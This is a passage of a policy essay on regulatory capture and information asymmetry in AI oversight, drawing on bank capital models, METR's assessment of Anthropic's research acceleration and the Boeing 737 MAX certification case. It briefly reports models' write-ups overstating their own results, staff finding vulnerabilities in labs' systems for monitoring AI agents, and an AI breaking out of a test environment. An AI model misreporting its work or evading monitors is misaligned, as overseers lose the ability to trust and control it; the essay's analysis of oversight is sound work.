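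Some evidence about AI systems is hard evidence, as in Laffont and Tirole's model of regulatory capture. If an AI system breaks out of its test environment, the logs can prove it. A finding that a system is not dangerous is much harder to verify. A low score might mean that the system lacks an ability, or that the testers didn't find the right way to draw it out. An official can confirm that the lab sent a report and still not know how hard its testers tried. To repeat the work, the agency would need specialists and access to the system, while it gets the lab's report for free.

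Some of the relevant evidence comes only from the labs. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment on choosing the next step in a research project. Claude matched a human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. Outsiders can't easily check these figures, but they are no sign of capture, because they give little reason to think there is less to regulate.

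Outside tests help, but they can be disputed and go out of date. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original measure of AI progress took people eight hours or less, so METR had to develop new ones as models improved, and it has since introduced harder tasks. Researchers and journalists cite the measure widely, but it also has critics, as the title of Transformer's *Against the METR graph* suggests. An agency that wanted to reject a lab's evaluation might have no agreed measure to replace it with.

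### What happened when banks supplied the numbers

German banking shows unusually clearly how companies' figures change when regulation depends on them. From 2007, banks could estimate each borrower's likelihood of default with their own models, once the supervisor had approved them. A lower estimate let the bank fund less of the loan with its own capital. Banks moved their loans to this system in stages, so in the same year one bank's estimate for a borrower could affect that bank's capital requirement while another bank's estimate for the same borrower did not.

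In *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021) found that banks' estimates of default risk were 22% to 29% lower for loans where the estimates affected capital requirements. If the rules had used actual default rates, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for these loans, an increase of 76%. Banks charged higher interest on these loans overall, which suggests they knew about the risk. The gap between capital requirements and actual losses was also wider where banks had more discretion over their models.

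The banks had this discretion, and the supervisor had approved their models, so the study does not show that anyone captured the supervisor. The banks also did not simply lower their old estimates, since the figures for existing loans did not change significantly when they moved to the new system. Behn and colleagues think the new incentives made the models themselves less accurate. A lab's evaluations could become less accurate in a similar way if permission to train depended on them, even if no one falsified a result.

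Agrell and Gautier assume that the regulator can produce better evidence than the company. For the most advanced AI models, the lab may be able to produce better evidence than the regulator, and the main danger would then be that it kept its best tests to itself. Leitner and Yilmaz (2017), in *Regulating a Model*, show how a regulator's demand to see everything can backfire. In their example, a detailed risk model would help a bank avoid some bad investments, but the regulator would also use it to forbid other investments that the bank wanted to make. If the regulator insists on seeing every model, the bank builds only a crude one and makes more bad investments.

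But if the bank needs the information badly enough, it will produce it even under full monitoring, and the regulator should then look at everything. Similarly, a lab that had to hand over all its test results might run fewer tests, depending on how much it needed the tests for its own work.

### Objections to the models

There is little direct evidence for models of capture. In *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the conclusion to their 2014 book on capture, Moss and Carpenter quote a 2006 review that called evidence on capture's causes and consequences "scarce", and say this was still broadly correct. Estache and Wren-Lewis attribute this to the difficulty of measuring corruption. Many studies use surveys of how corrupt people believe a country to be, although people may not notice the most damaging kinds of corruption. One such study found that electricity distributors in Latin America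 were less efficient where national corruption was higher, but it did not show that an agency hid what it knew about a particular company.

Laffont and Tirole's model is especially hard to test because it predicts that nobody will pay bribes if the legislature responds well. An absence of bribes would fit the model, but it would also fit if companies never tried to bribe anyone. The model also requires that agencies gain something by reporting bad news, which is easier to check. Most officials earn the same salary whether or not they report it. Moss and Carpenter suspect that strong capture is quite rare, but it would be nearly universal if salary were all that mattered, because any company with a stake could outbid the legislature.

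Laffont and Tirole answer this by counting officials' concern for public service as part of the cost of doing favours. A legislature can reward or punish an agency through its budget and powers as well as through pay. If officials in the worked example were so scrupulous that each unit of benefit cost the lab 60, a reward of 1 would keep them honest. But the model is then of little use for judging how likely capture is until someone measures how scrupulous officials are.

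Relying on companies for information can also bias regulators' decisions towards those companies without any capture. Moss and Carpenter summarise work by the political scientist Nolan McCarty, in which regulators of complex fields who sincerely pursue the public interest may still reach decisions that suit the companies whose information they need. Even so, the public may be better off than under a ban or no regulation.

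Laffont and Tirole also assume that the legislature serves the public, which they call "clearly an oversimplification". Limiting the powers of such a legislature could only do harm, so the model cannot explain why constitutions impose limits. They drop the assumption of a well-meaning decision-maker in a companion paper, *The Politics of Government Decision Making* (1989), which examines why some regulators are allowed to set a utility's prices but not to subsidize it. A trustworthy regulator would do better with both powers. If the regulator might side with the company, it may be worth forbidding subsidies, depending on how costly collusion is and how well consumers and the press can detect it.

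A lab might also influence the agency through legislators, which Estache and Wren-Lewis call indirect capture. The same legislators would write any fixed rule, so their openness to influence is a problem for fixed rules as well as for discretion.

Reputation gives officials another reason to resist industry. Carpenter's *Reputation and Power* describes how the Food and Drug Administration cultivated a reputation for competence and vigilance, which became the main source of its power over the drug industry. In the Harvard Gazette's *Peering into gearworks of FDA* (2010), he explains that this reputation is compelling because people believe the agency has kept them safe. In the worked example, if officials expected to lose at least 20 in reputation by hiding a hazard, the legislature would not need to pay them a reward, and honest discretion would cost 9 + 0.15H. But the expected loss depends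 on the chance of exposure. If officials would lose 100 in a scandal but saw a 10% chance of discovery, their expected loss would be only 10, and the lab could outbid it. A new AI regulator would also lack the reputation that the Food and Drug Administration built over the last century.

Concern for reputation can also make officials more lenient. Agrell and Gautier discuss Leaver's research on American utility commissions, which starts from the idea that regulators avoid tough decisions because the company might publicly attack their competence. Regulators with shorter terms, who faced reappointment sooner, were less likely to open a price review when a utility's costs had fallen, and utilities earned more under them. An AI regulator on a short term might be similarly reluctant to refuse a training run if the lab could make a convincing public case that the refusal was a technical mistake.

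## What AI labs know that regulators do not

The second premise of the argument about AI labs is that a regulator depends on them for facts and expertise. A lab can see unreleased models and internal records that outsiders can't. It also employs more people who can interpret them, has far more computing power for tests, and learns about each advance first. Congress could narrow some of these gaps with funding, but narrowing others would require legal powers. The labs themselves also don't know some of what a regulator would most like to know.

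### Access to models and records

Fist and colleagues explain that officials following automated AI research from outside would need to know how much computing power goes to experiments that AI systems designed, how often people review the systems' work, and how far a lab's internal models are ahead of its public ones. US law requires labs to disclose almost none of this. In January 2024 the federal government used the Defense Production Act, which gives it special powers over industry, to privately collect some information on frontier AI. It proposed a permanent reporting rule that September but never finalised it.

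CAISSI, a centre within the standards agency NIST, now relies on voluntary agreements. NIST describes it in *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* as industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Access to AI models can be uneven across the rest of government. Weeks after Anthropic released Claude Mythos, a model with unusual hacking ability, the federal agency that defends critical infrastructure against cyberattack still could not use it, according to the Institute for Progress.

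The closest outside look at automated AI research so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of 2.5 full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks inside the company, from August to October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

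Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Readers therefore have METR's conclusion without most of the grounds for it. But METR saw the evidence, and a regulator with a legal right to the same records would see it too.

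A lab's public statements can also differ from what it tells an evaluator. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. In the private version, it gave a central estimate of just below a twofold speed-up and thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97 times.

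In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic could defend its public wording as a fair reading of uncertain data. But a lab that needed a licence would have a strong reason to choose whichever fair reading put its models below the threshold, and an official who saw only the public version would not know how close the models were to it.

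Unreleased models matter for the same reason. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), an essay on recursive self-improvement (AI that builds better AI), argues that someone looking only at public models could explain the data as a single jump with Mythos. The faster trend becomes clear only when Anthropic's internal models are added to the chart.

### Staff, pay and budgets

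CAISI had about $15 million for fiscal year 2026: $10 million from Congress and $5 million from a government technology fund, which was half of a two-year loan. The White House asked for $27 million for 2027. The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre needs a staff of 184 and at least $84 million a year to do the work the administration has given it. Fist and colleagues think managing a response to automated AI research would probably take much more.

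The estimate assumes an average salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal scale in Washington. Other costs bring the total to about $350,000 per person. Senior researchers and team leaders would need higher salaries than that scale allows, so CAISSI would have to use special hiring powers to compete with the labs. A 2026 Senate bill would extend NIST's authority to hire critical technical experts until 2035, according to an unofficial summary by congress.wiki (2026).

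The labs have far more money than regulators. The Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026) that Anthropic's share offering was worth about $81 billion, enough to fund a centre costing $84 million a year for more than 900 years. Even METR, a nonprofit, raised about $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, nearly five times CAISSI's budget for the year.

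The Institute for Progress calculates that CAISI would get $850 million a year, more than fifty times its 2026 budget, if the US devoted the same share of government spending to it as Britain does to its AI Security Institute. The EU AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules for general-purpose models, gets technical assistance from METR, which is also a partner of the British institute. Public bodies may therefore rely on outsiders for expertise without relying on the labs, although METR itself needs the labs for access.

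Governments can also hire from the labs. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming chief scientist of the UK institute. In 2026 the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to run CAISI, but replaced Burns with Chris Fall before Burns had finished onboarding (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). People also move from government to the labs. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of CAISI when it was called the US AI Safety Institute, joined Anthropic in 2025.

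Former lab researchers would bring a new regulator skills it lacks, but perhaps also the sympathy for former colleagues that Kwak described in banking. A regulator that refused to hire them would avoid some of that sympathy, but it would have to rely more on the labs to explain their own evidence.

A few good people with access can find out a lot, so the gap in skill is narrower than it looks from a comparison of budgets. METR's team at Anthropic cost about $185,000 in labour, at a rate of $350,000 a year per person. In March 2026 METR reported that one staff member had spent three weeks attacking parts of Anthropic's system for monitoring its AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did the same at OpenAI and found new vulnerabilities there too.

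### Computing power and time

The Institute for Progress budgets 8% of staff and overhead costs for computing, or roughly $5.7 million a year for 184 people. This would pay for many tests of finished models, but testing a model well takes more than one run. A model's score depends on the software around it, so testers have to try many set-ups to find out what it can do. They then have to read long records of its reasoning to check whether it solved the problem or the test was flawed.

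Labs can also run their models at a scale that outsiders can't. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, says that AI companies use "like 10,000x more compute" on their models than ordinary users do. The figure is loose, but it suggests that some abilities could appear inside a lab before anyone outside can afford to look for them. Labs often give evaluators free use of their models, which saves the evaluators money but gives the lab influence over how much testing takes place.

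Delays are harder to fix with money. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.6 months, as METR reported in November, it grew by about 60% during METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic. It would have doubled by November 5, when METR published its review of the mid-July models.

Tests also become less useful as models improve. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR found that Claude Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, close to the most METR could measure without new tasks. METR's November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), used harder tasks and put public models at up to 27 hours. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". One reason is that making a harder test requires finding skilled people to do days of work, or estimating how long they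 would need.

The Institute for Progress expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, which would let CAISSI move the engineers who built them to other work. METR's experience suggests this is too optimistic for automated AI research. If CAISSI had to keep rebuilding its tests, $84 million would buy less oversight than the estimate assumes.

### Why research is harder to judge than a product

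A regulator can test a finished model by giving it dangerous tasks. To judge automated research, the regulator has to estimate how much of the work AI systems did and how quickly the research would have gone without them. Anthropic argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the labs.

Anthropic's 26% estimate for August, also reported by Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, illustrates the difficulty. An outsider checking the ratings that Anthropic's models gave would need the records, the rating instructions and a sample of human ratings for comparison. The lab's incentives don't settle whether the figure might be too high or too low, because a lab that wanted a licence would prefer a low number and one that wanted to impress investors might prefer a high one.

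Even if the 26% figure were perfectly accurate, it would be a poor measure of how much Claude speeds up research. If Claude did its 26% instantly and people did the other 74%, one task after another, at their old pace, the same work would take 74% of the time, so research would go about 1.35 times as fast. If Claude also helped people do their share twice as quickly, research would go about 2.7 times as fast. But if Claude led only projects that nobody would otherwise have bothered with, the speed-up might be close to zero.

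Asking employees doesn't settle how much AI speeds up their work. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Anthropic had surveyed staff on how they used its model, but METR considered the results weak evidence because of the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. People can also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 trial, METR randomly decided which tasks experienced programmers could use AI for. The programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. AI tools have improved a great deal since then, but people may be no better at estimating the time saved.

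There is also no agreed way to convert staff productivity into lab progress. Anthropic said that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain from AI roughly ten times the one it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this. On its reading, Anthropic's statement implies that staff would have to work about 40 times as fast to double progress. Redwood Research's own guess is about 5 times, and another group's model gives about 8. If staff really had become 4 times as productive, which Redwood Research doubts, the lab would be nearly at double speed by Redwood Research's conversion but far below it by Anthropic's. An official applying a standard such as "no major acceleration without extra safeguards" would have to choose between these conversions, and the choice could determine whether the lab met the standard.

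METR's assessment had the same problem despite its unusual access. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimated acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other labs' models. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If Anthropic's pace had doubled, that share implies it would have reached 1.2 times its earlier pace without AI. If AI caused only half of the acceleration, the figure would be 1.5. Any threshold under the pacing proposal that depended on AI's contribution would rest on a similar guess.

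METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its researchers and Anthropic's were both very uncertain. In Laffont and Tirole's model, the company knows the truth and the legislature doesn't, but here the lab itself may not know how much AI has sped up its work. It can still benefit from the uncertainty, because it decides which of several honest estimates to send to the regulator.

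### Employees as a source

Employees could tell a regulator what a lab leaves out of its reports. A dispute at OpenAI shows how easily regulators could lose this source. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. According to Chan's (2026) Associated Press report, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, OpenAI said that an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

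Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026) describes an open letter in which the three researchers denied mishandling sensitive information. Korbak said OpenAI's stated reason for firing him was how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI itself had brought in to investigate the hacking incident at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. He said talking to METR was his job. According to the letter, Balesni had been working with other companies on ways to keep AI systems open to monitoring, and had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing anything. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

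OpenAI did not say what information it thought the three had mishandled, so outsiders can't judge whether the firings were fair. A company can have good reasons to punish leaks, even to a safety organisation. But if Korbak's account is right, an employee can be fired over conversations with an evaluator that the employer had invited. The researchers said former colleagues had become afraid to speak. That could happen even if OpenAI's account is correct, because staff who are unsure what they may share will share less than the rules allow.

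Whistleblower law covers only some of what lab employees could tell regulators. Fist and colleagues note that California's SB 53 can protect employees who reasonably believe that their lab's automated research creates a catastrophic danger or breaks the law. A researcher who tells an evaluator why a monitoring system is unreliable may not believe either of these things, so the law may not protect them. A regulator with a legal right to question staff would learn more, because employees take less risk when they have to answer than when they volunteer information.

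### What outsiders can find out for themselves

Outsiders can establish some important facts without a lab's cooperation. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. Epoch AI let them run thousands of dollars' worth of experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results, but Epoch AI could measure the gains itself.

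CAISSI could afford many tests like this even on its present budget, but each is useful only for a short time. Two newer models already had information about the human method, so their better results were no longer clear evidence of invention, though they still did not fully solve the task. A test of public models also can't show what a lab's unreleased models can do with far more computing power.

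Outsiders can detect a change in the pace of AI progress too. Epoch AI combines public test results into an index of AI capabilities and found that the best score grew about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. The change roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with labs' growing use of reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error. But public scores can't show how much either contributed, and a regulator that waited for those scores would learn of an acceleration only after it had begun.

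Regulators could themselves use AI to search logs or read the huge submissions that worry Wagner, much as METR used most of its free access to Anthropic's models for data analysis. AI is less help in deciding what to look for. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models may soon get better at this. But the best models come from the labs that the regulator would be inspecting, so it would be wise to check one lab's records with another company's model.

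### Which parts of the gap money could close

The easiest things for a regulator to buy are the skill and computing power for ordinary safety tests. With $84 million a year, CAISSI could hire enough specialists to find the weak points in a lab's evidence, and it could repeat the most important tests. It would still know less than the lab, but officials don't need to know how to build a frontier model to notice that a survey is too small or that a conclusion doesn't follow from the evidence.

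Regulators' access to what labs know is mainly a legal problem. Fist and colleagues suggest that CAISSI could sign contracts with labs to support safety work, for example by subsidising computing power for research teams. This might secure some cooperation, but a company that can sell $81 billion of shares has little need for a subsidy. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. A permanent power to inspect records and question staff would be more useful to a regulator than a single subpoena, and would cost little compared with CAISSI's payroll.

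Money and legal powers together could reduce the delay. Fist and colleagues want CAISSI to place staff inside the labs to follow research as it happens, instead of starting an eleven-week study afterwards. These officials would get information sooner, but working every day alongside the people they were supposed to judge would increase the risk of cultural capture.

Even with a bigger budget and full access, a regulator would not know how fast a lab would progress without AI. The lab could produce better evidence by randomly choosing some research tasks for staff to do without AI, as METR did with programmers. The experiment would still miss effects on the lab as a whole, such as competition between projects for computing power. It would also slow the lab's research, so a regulator would probably have to require it.

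## Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A regulator that is short of staff and skill can let a company's own employees do part of its work. The FAA has certified aircraft this way for more than fifty years, and the Boeing 737 MAX is the best-known case of it going wrong. The FAA certified the model in March 2017. One MAX crashed off Indonesia in October 2018 and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. Both times, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which kept pushing the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, with the FAA's agreement.

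### How the FAA delegates

Before a manufacturer can sell a new airliner, the FAA has to approve the design by issuing a type certificate. The manufacturer must show that the design meets the FAA's requirements, and the FAA must find that it does. Under delegated certification, the manufacturer's employees make many of these findings for the agency. Regulators in other countries delegate too, because a manufacturer's engineers know the product best.

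The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, traces the present American system to 2005, when the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Under ODA, the FAA authorises a company to have a unit of its own employees carry out inspections, tests and approvals on the agency's behalf. The FAA intended these delegates to handle well-understood or low-risk designs while its own engineers kept the safety-critical and novel ones. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

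ODA also changed whom the delegates answered to. Previously the FAA appointed individual engineers, who dealt regularly with a contact at the agency. Under ODA, Boeing appoints and manages its delegates, and its managers filter what the delegates send to the FAA. The FAA wanted this partly because its experts were getting too many enquiries. An engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that delegates used to know they would lose their livelihood if they didn't decide as the FAA would, and that this check no longer exists.

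Boeing had about 1,500 delegates. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. (The Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 staff and 23 engineers.) Either count gives more than 60 delegates for each FAA engineer, and the engineers also had their own certification work. The FAA delegated more of that work to Boeing as the MAX project went on, from 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016, four months before it approved the plane.

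### A changed 737

In 2011 Boeing faced a new, more fuel-efficient Airbus and believed it had no time to design a plane from scratch, so it put larger engines on the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a modified plane must generally meet current requirements. A manufacturer can use older ones if the change is not significant, if it does not affect the part in question, or if meeting the current requirement would be impractical or add little to safety.

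The FAA treated the MAX as a changed 737 and certified it against a mixture of requirements, some dating from 1967. After the crashes, the agency set up the Joint Authorities Technical Review, a team that included specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. The team's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), concluded that the FAA had followed the Changed Product Rule, but that the process dealt with changes one at a time and didn't properly account for how they would interact.

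The FAA also let Boeing leave out a modern crew-alerting system, which shows pilots what has failed and which warning to deal with first. Boeing argued that installing one would be impractical and expensive, and the FAA agreed. Every other Boeing airliner family has such a system. The House Transportation Committee thinks one might have reduced the pilots' confusion in both crashes.

The FAA also had to judge how much training pilots of the older 737 would need to fly the MAX. One of Boeing's design objectives was that they would not need simulator training. Under a 2011 contract with Southwest Airlines, Boeing had to cut the price of each MAX by at least $1 million if the FAA required that training. Southwest had ordered 200 planes and had an option on 191 more, so the FAA's decision was worth between $200 million and nearly $400 million to Boeing on this contract alone. The FAA did not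 require simulator training.

### MCAS from design to approval

The MAX's engines were too big to fit under the wings in the old position, so Boeing mounted them further forward and higher. When the nose was already high, engine thrust could pitch it up further and bring the plane closer to a stall, in which the wings lose lift. In a steep, high-speed turn that the FAA requires as a test, the control column also offered less resistance than it should have. Boeing first considered fitting small metal vanes to the wings. When these didn't solve the problem, it added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. This software lowers the nose by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

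In November 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator when MCAS activated unexpectedly, and judged the result "catastrophic". FAA guidance assumes that pilots react within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six internal documents between 2015 and 2018, and at least four delegates knew of it. The committee found no evidence that anyone told the FAA, and no regulation required them to.

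In 2013 Boeing employees decided to describe MCAS outside the company as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, because presenting it as a new function might, according to the minutes, bring "a greater certification and training impact". A delegate agreed. Boeing later told the committee that it had never hidden MCAS and had repeatedly identified it to the FAA by name as something new. The committee accepts that Boeing didn't hide MCAS from regulators or from some airlines, but accuses the company of playing the system down and of concealing its existence from pilots.

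The plane had two sensors measuring the angle between its nose and the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one at a time. In 2015 a delegate asked whether this left MCAS vulnerable to a single sensor failure, but Boeing kept the design.

On 30 March 2016, Boeing's programme leaders approved a redesign that made MCAS much more powerful, letting it move the stabiliser further near a stall at low speed, where the MAX did not handle well enough. Hours later, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the two decisions. The chief project engineer, who approved the redesign, later said he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond.

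The FAA's test pilots knew about the redesign because they took part in the flight tests, but they didn't tell other offices. The group responsible for manuals and training agreed to remove MCAS from the manual without knowing about the redesign, and the office overseeing Boeing's delegates didn't know about it either. The FAA had at first kept the review of the MCAS safety documents for itself but later delegated it, and Boeing didn't update its certification plans after the redesign.

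Another warning came before certification, when MCAS repeatedly worked against the pilot on a test flight in June 2016. A delegate raised concerns about the repeated activation and the effect of faulty sensor data. Boeing reviewed the first concern, found "No real requirement violation" and made minor adjustments. Colleagues largely dismissed the second, and the delegate did not tell the FAA about either. After making MCAS stronger, Boeing never reanalyzed what would happen if one or more components failed.

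After the first crash, the FAA also had to judge whether to ground the MAX. In November 2018 it let the plane keep flying but ordered Boeing's customers to add emergency instructions to their flight manuals. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

### Pressure on delegates and overruled specialists

Investigators disagreed about how much of the blame lay with delegation itself. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that extensive delegation does not compromise safety if the FAA stays adequately involved. But the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were good enough. In February 2021, the Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General reported that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But the FAA had not fully understood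 Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash, and the ODA system did not make delegates independent enough. According to Dowling (2021), in *FAA again under fire over MAX certification process*, this was partly because engineers could work on a design for Boeing and then approve it for the FAA. AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA* (2021) adds that the FAA did not focus its oversight on the highest risks.

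Boeing's own November 2016 survey suggests that delegates felt the conflict. Of those who responded, 39% reported "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. A whistleblower gave the survey to the committee. Two leaders of the MAX programme told investigators they knew about the survey but did not think undue pressure was a significant problem. The survey doesn't show how often pressure changed a finding, but delegates who are afraid to report pressure are less likely to tell the FAA about a design problem.

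The FAA's own staff had similar complaints. In a survey from late 2019 to early 2020, 56% of respondents in the aircraft certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. One employee compared meetings with Boeing to bringing "Nerf weapons" to a knife fight. Only a quarter of the 7,147 staff in the FAA's wider safety organisation answered the survey, and people with grievances may have been more likely to respond. Still, respondents were selective in their criticism. They mainly distrusted senior leaders, and 71% thought their immediate manager supported safety.

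The House Transportation Committee describes three cases in which FAA managers rejected or did not act on their specialists' advice:

- **Rudder cable.** If an engine bursts, fragments can cut the cable that moves the rudder. A DC-10 lost its flight controls in a similar way in 1989, and 112 people died. FAA specialists thought the MAX's cable needed better protection, and an expert panel and a review board agreed with them. Managers approved the existing design over the objections of at least 18 FAA officials, 13 of them technical experts.
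- **Lightning protection.** Boeing removed copper foil that protected the fuel tanks in the wings of another plane, the 787, from lightning. The FAA's oversight office rejected the change on 22 February 2019. Boeing appealed, and managers reversed the decision a week later.
- **Lithium batteries.** During certification of the 787, an FAA engineer proposed a steel box around the plane's batteries. According to a former colleague, managers didn't support the idea and left the decision to Boeing's delegates, who decided against a box. After two battery incidents in January 2013, the FAA grounded the 787 and required a steel box.

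Managers are entitled to overrule specialists, and an agency that always followed its most cautious engineer would approve very little. But in the battery case, the FAA later adopted the engineer's proposal. The other two cases are less clear, because a design can be acceptable even if many experts would have preferred a safer one. The committee doesn't say how often managers backed their specialists against Boeing, so these cases alone can't show how one-sided the decisions were.

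### Was the FAA captured?

The committee blames the crashes partly on "regulatory capture", but it uses the term more loosely than Carpenter and Moss do. They ask for proof that regulation repeatedly shifted against the public interest, and that the industry intended the shift and helped to cause it.

The MCAS case has unusually good evidence of intent and action. Boeing's minutes record a wish to avoid closer scrutiny, its contract with Southwest shows what it stood to lose, and its technical pilot made the request that took MCAS out of the manual. The case also fits Laffont and Tirole's account of captured information. Boeing gained when the delegates who knew about MCAS's problems kept quiet, and it didn't need to bribe them because it already paid their salaries and managed their careers.

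It is harder to show that the FAA's decisions were against the public interest given what its officials knew at the time. The officials who agreed to remove MCAS from the manual thought it was a mild system that pilots would rarely notice. Their decision would have been indefensible if they had known about the redesign and the simulator test, but they knew about neither. Capture also requires a pattern of decisions, and MCAS was only one system on one plane.

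The overruled specialists and the growth of delegation show more of a pattern. In 2012 Congress told the FAA to work with industry on improving certification. The FAA set up a committee, co-chaired by an FAA manager and a Boeing ODA official, whose recommendations led the agency to expand ODA. Industry groups were still calling for more delegation in 2015, while unions representing FAA staff warned that the agency lacked the people to supervise it. In 2017 the unions complained that the office overseeing Boeing was "focused on meeting Boeing certification needs". But Congress had ordered the reform, and industry's proposals might have made certification faster without making aircraft less safe. Industry participation in a public reform is weaker evidence of capture than concealment is.

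These cases support a finding of weak, corrosive capture in the FAA's dealings with Boeing, but not of strong capture, since flying would hardly have been safer with no certification. According to the Joint Authorities Technical Review, airliners worldwide averaged one fatal crash for every 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. American airlines had one passenger death between 2010 and 2018, on more than ten million flights a year. Pilot training, air traffic control and other factors besides certification contributed to this record, and much of the fifty-year history of delegation predates ODA. The American figure also excludes both MAX crashes, because foreign airlines were flying the planes.

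### The case for deception

If Boeing deceived the FAA, the agency may not have been captured. In January 2021 Boeing settled a criminal charge of conspiring to defraud the United States. It admitted that two of its technical pilots had given misleading information about MCAS to the FAA group responsible for training and manuals. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2021) puts the penalties and compensation at more than $2.5 billion. A jury acquitted the only pilot prosecutors tried, and in November 2025 a judge dismissed the case against Boeing at the government's request.

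Deception explains the decision on the manual well, and probably the one on training too. If the officials had known that MCAS could push the nose down hard at low speed, they would have had an obvious reason to tell pilots about it. But the FAA's test pilots did know about the redesign, so better communication inside the agency could have exposed the deception. Deception also can't explain the decisions on the rudder cable or the lightning protection, because managers knew about their specialists' objections.

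A less famous fault shows how concealment and leniency can combine. The MAX had an alert that warned pilots when its two sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing discovered that the alert did not work on more than 80% of the planes. With a delegate's consent, it decided to postpone the repair until 2020. By the time of the first crash, it had delivered about 200 planes with the fault. DeFazio and Larsen, the members of Congress who led the House investigation, say that Boeing hid the problem from the FAA, airlines and pilots for more than a year. In July 2019 the FAA confirmed that the alert had to work on every plane because it was part of the approved design. As of September 2020, the House committee knew of no action the FAA had taken against Boeing over the fault.

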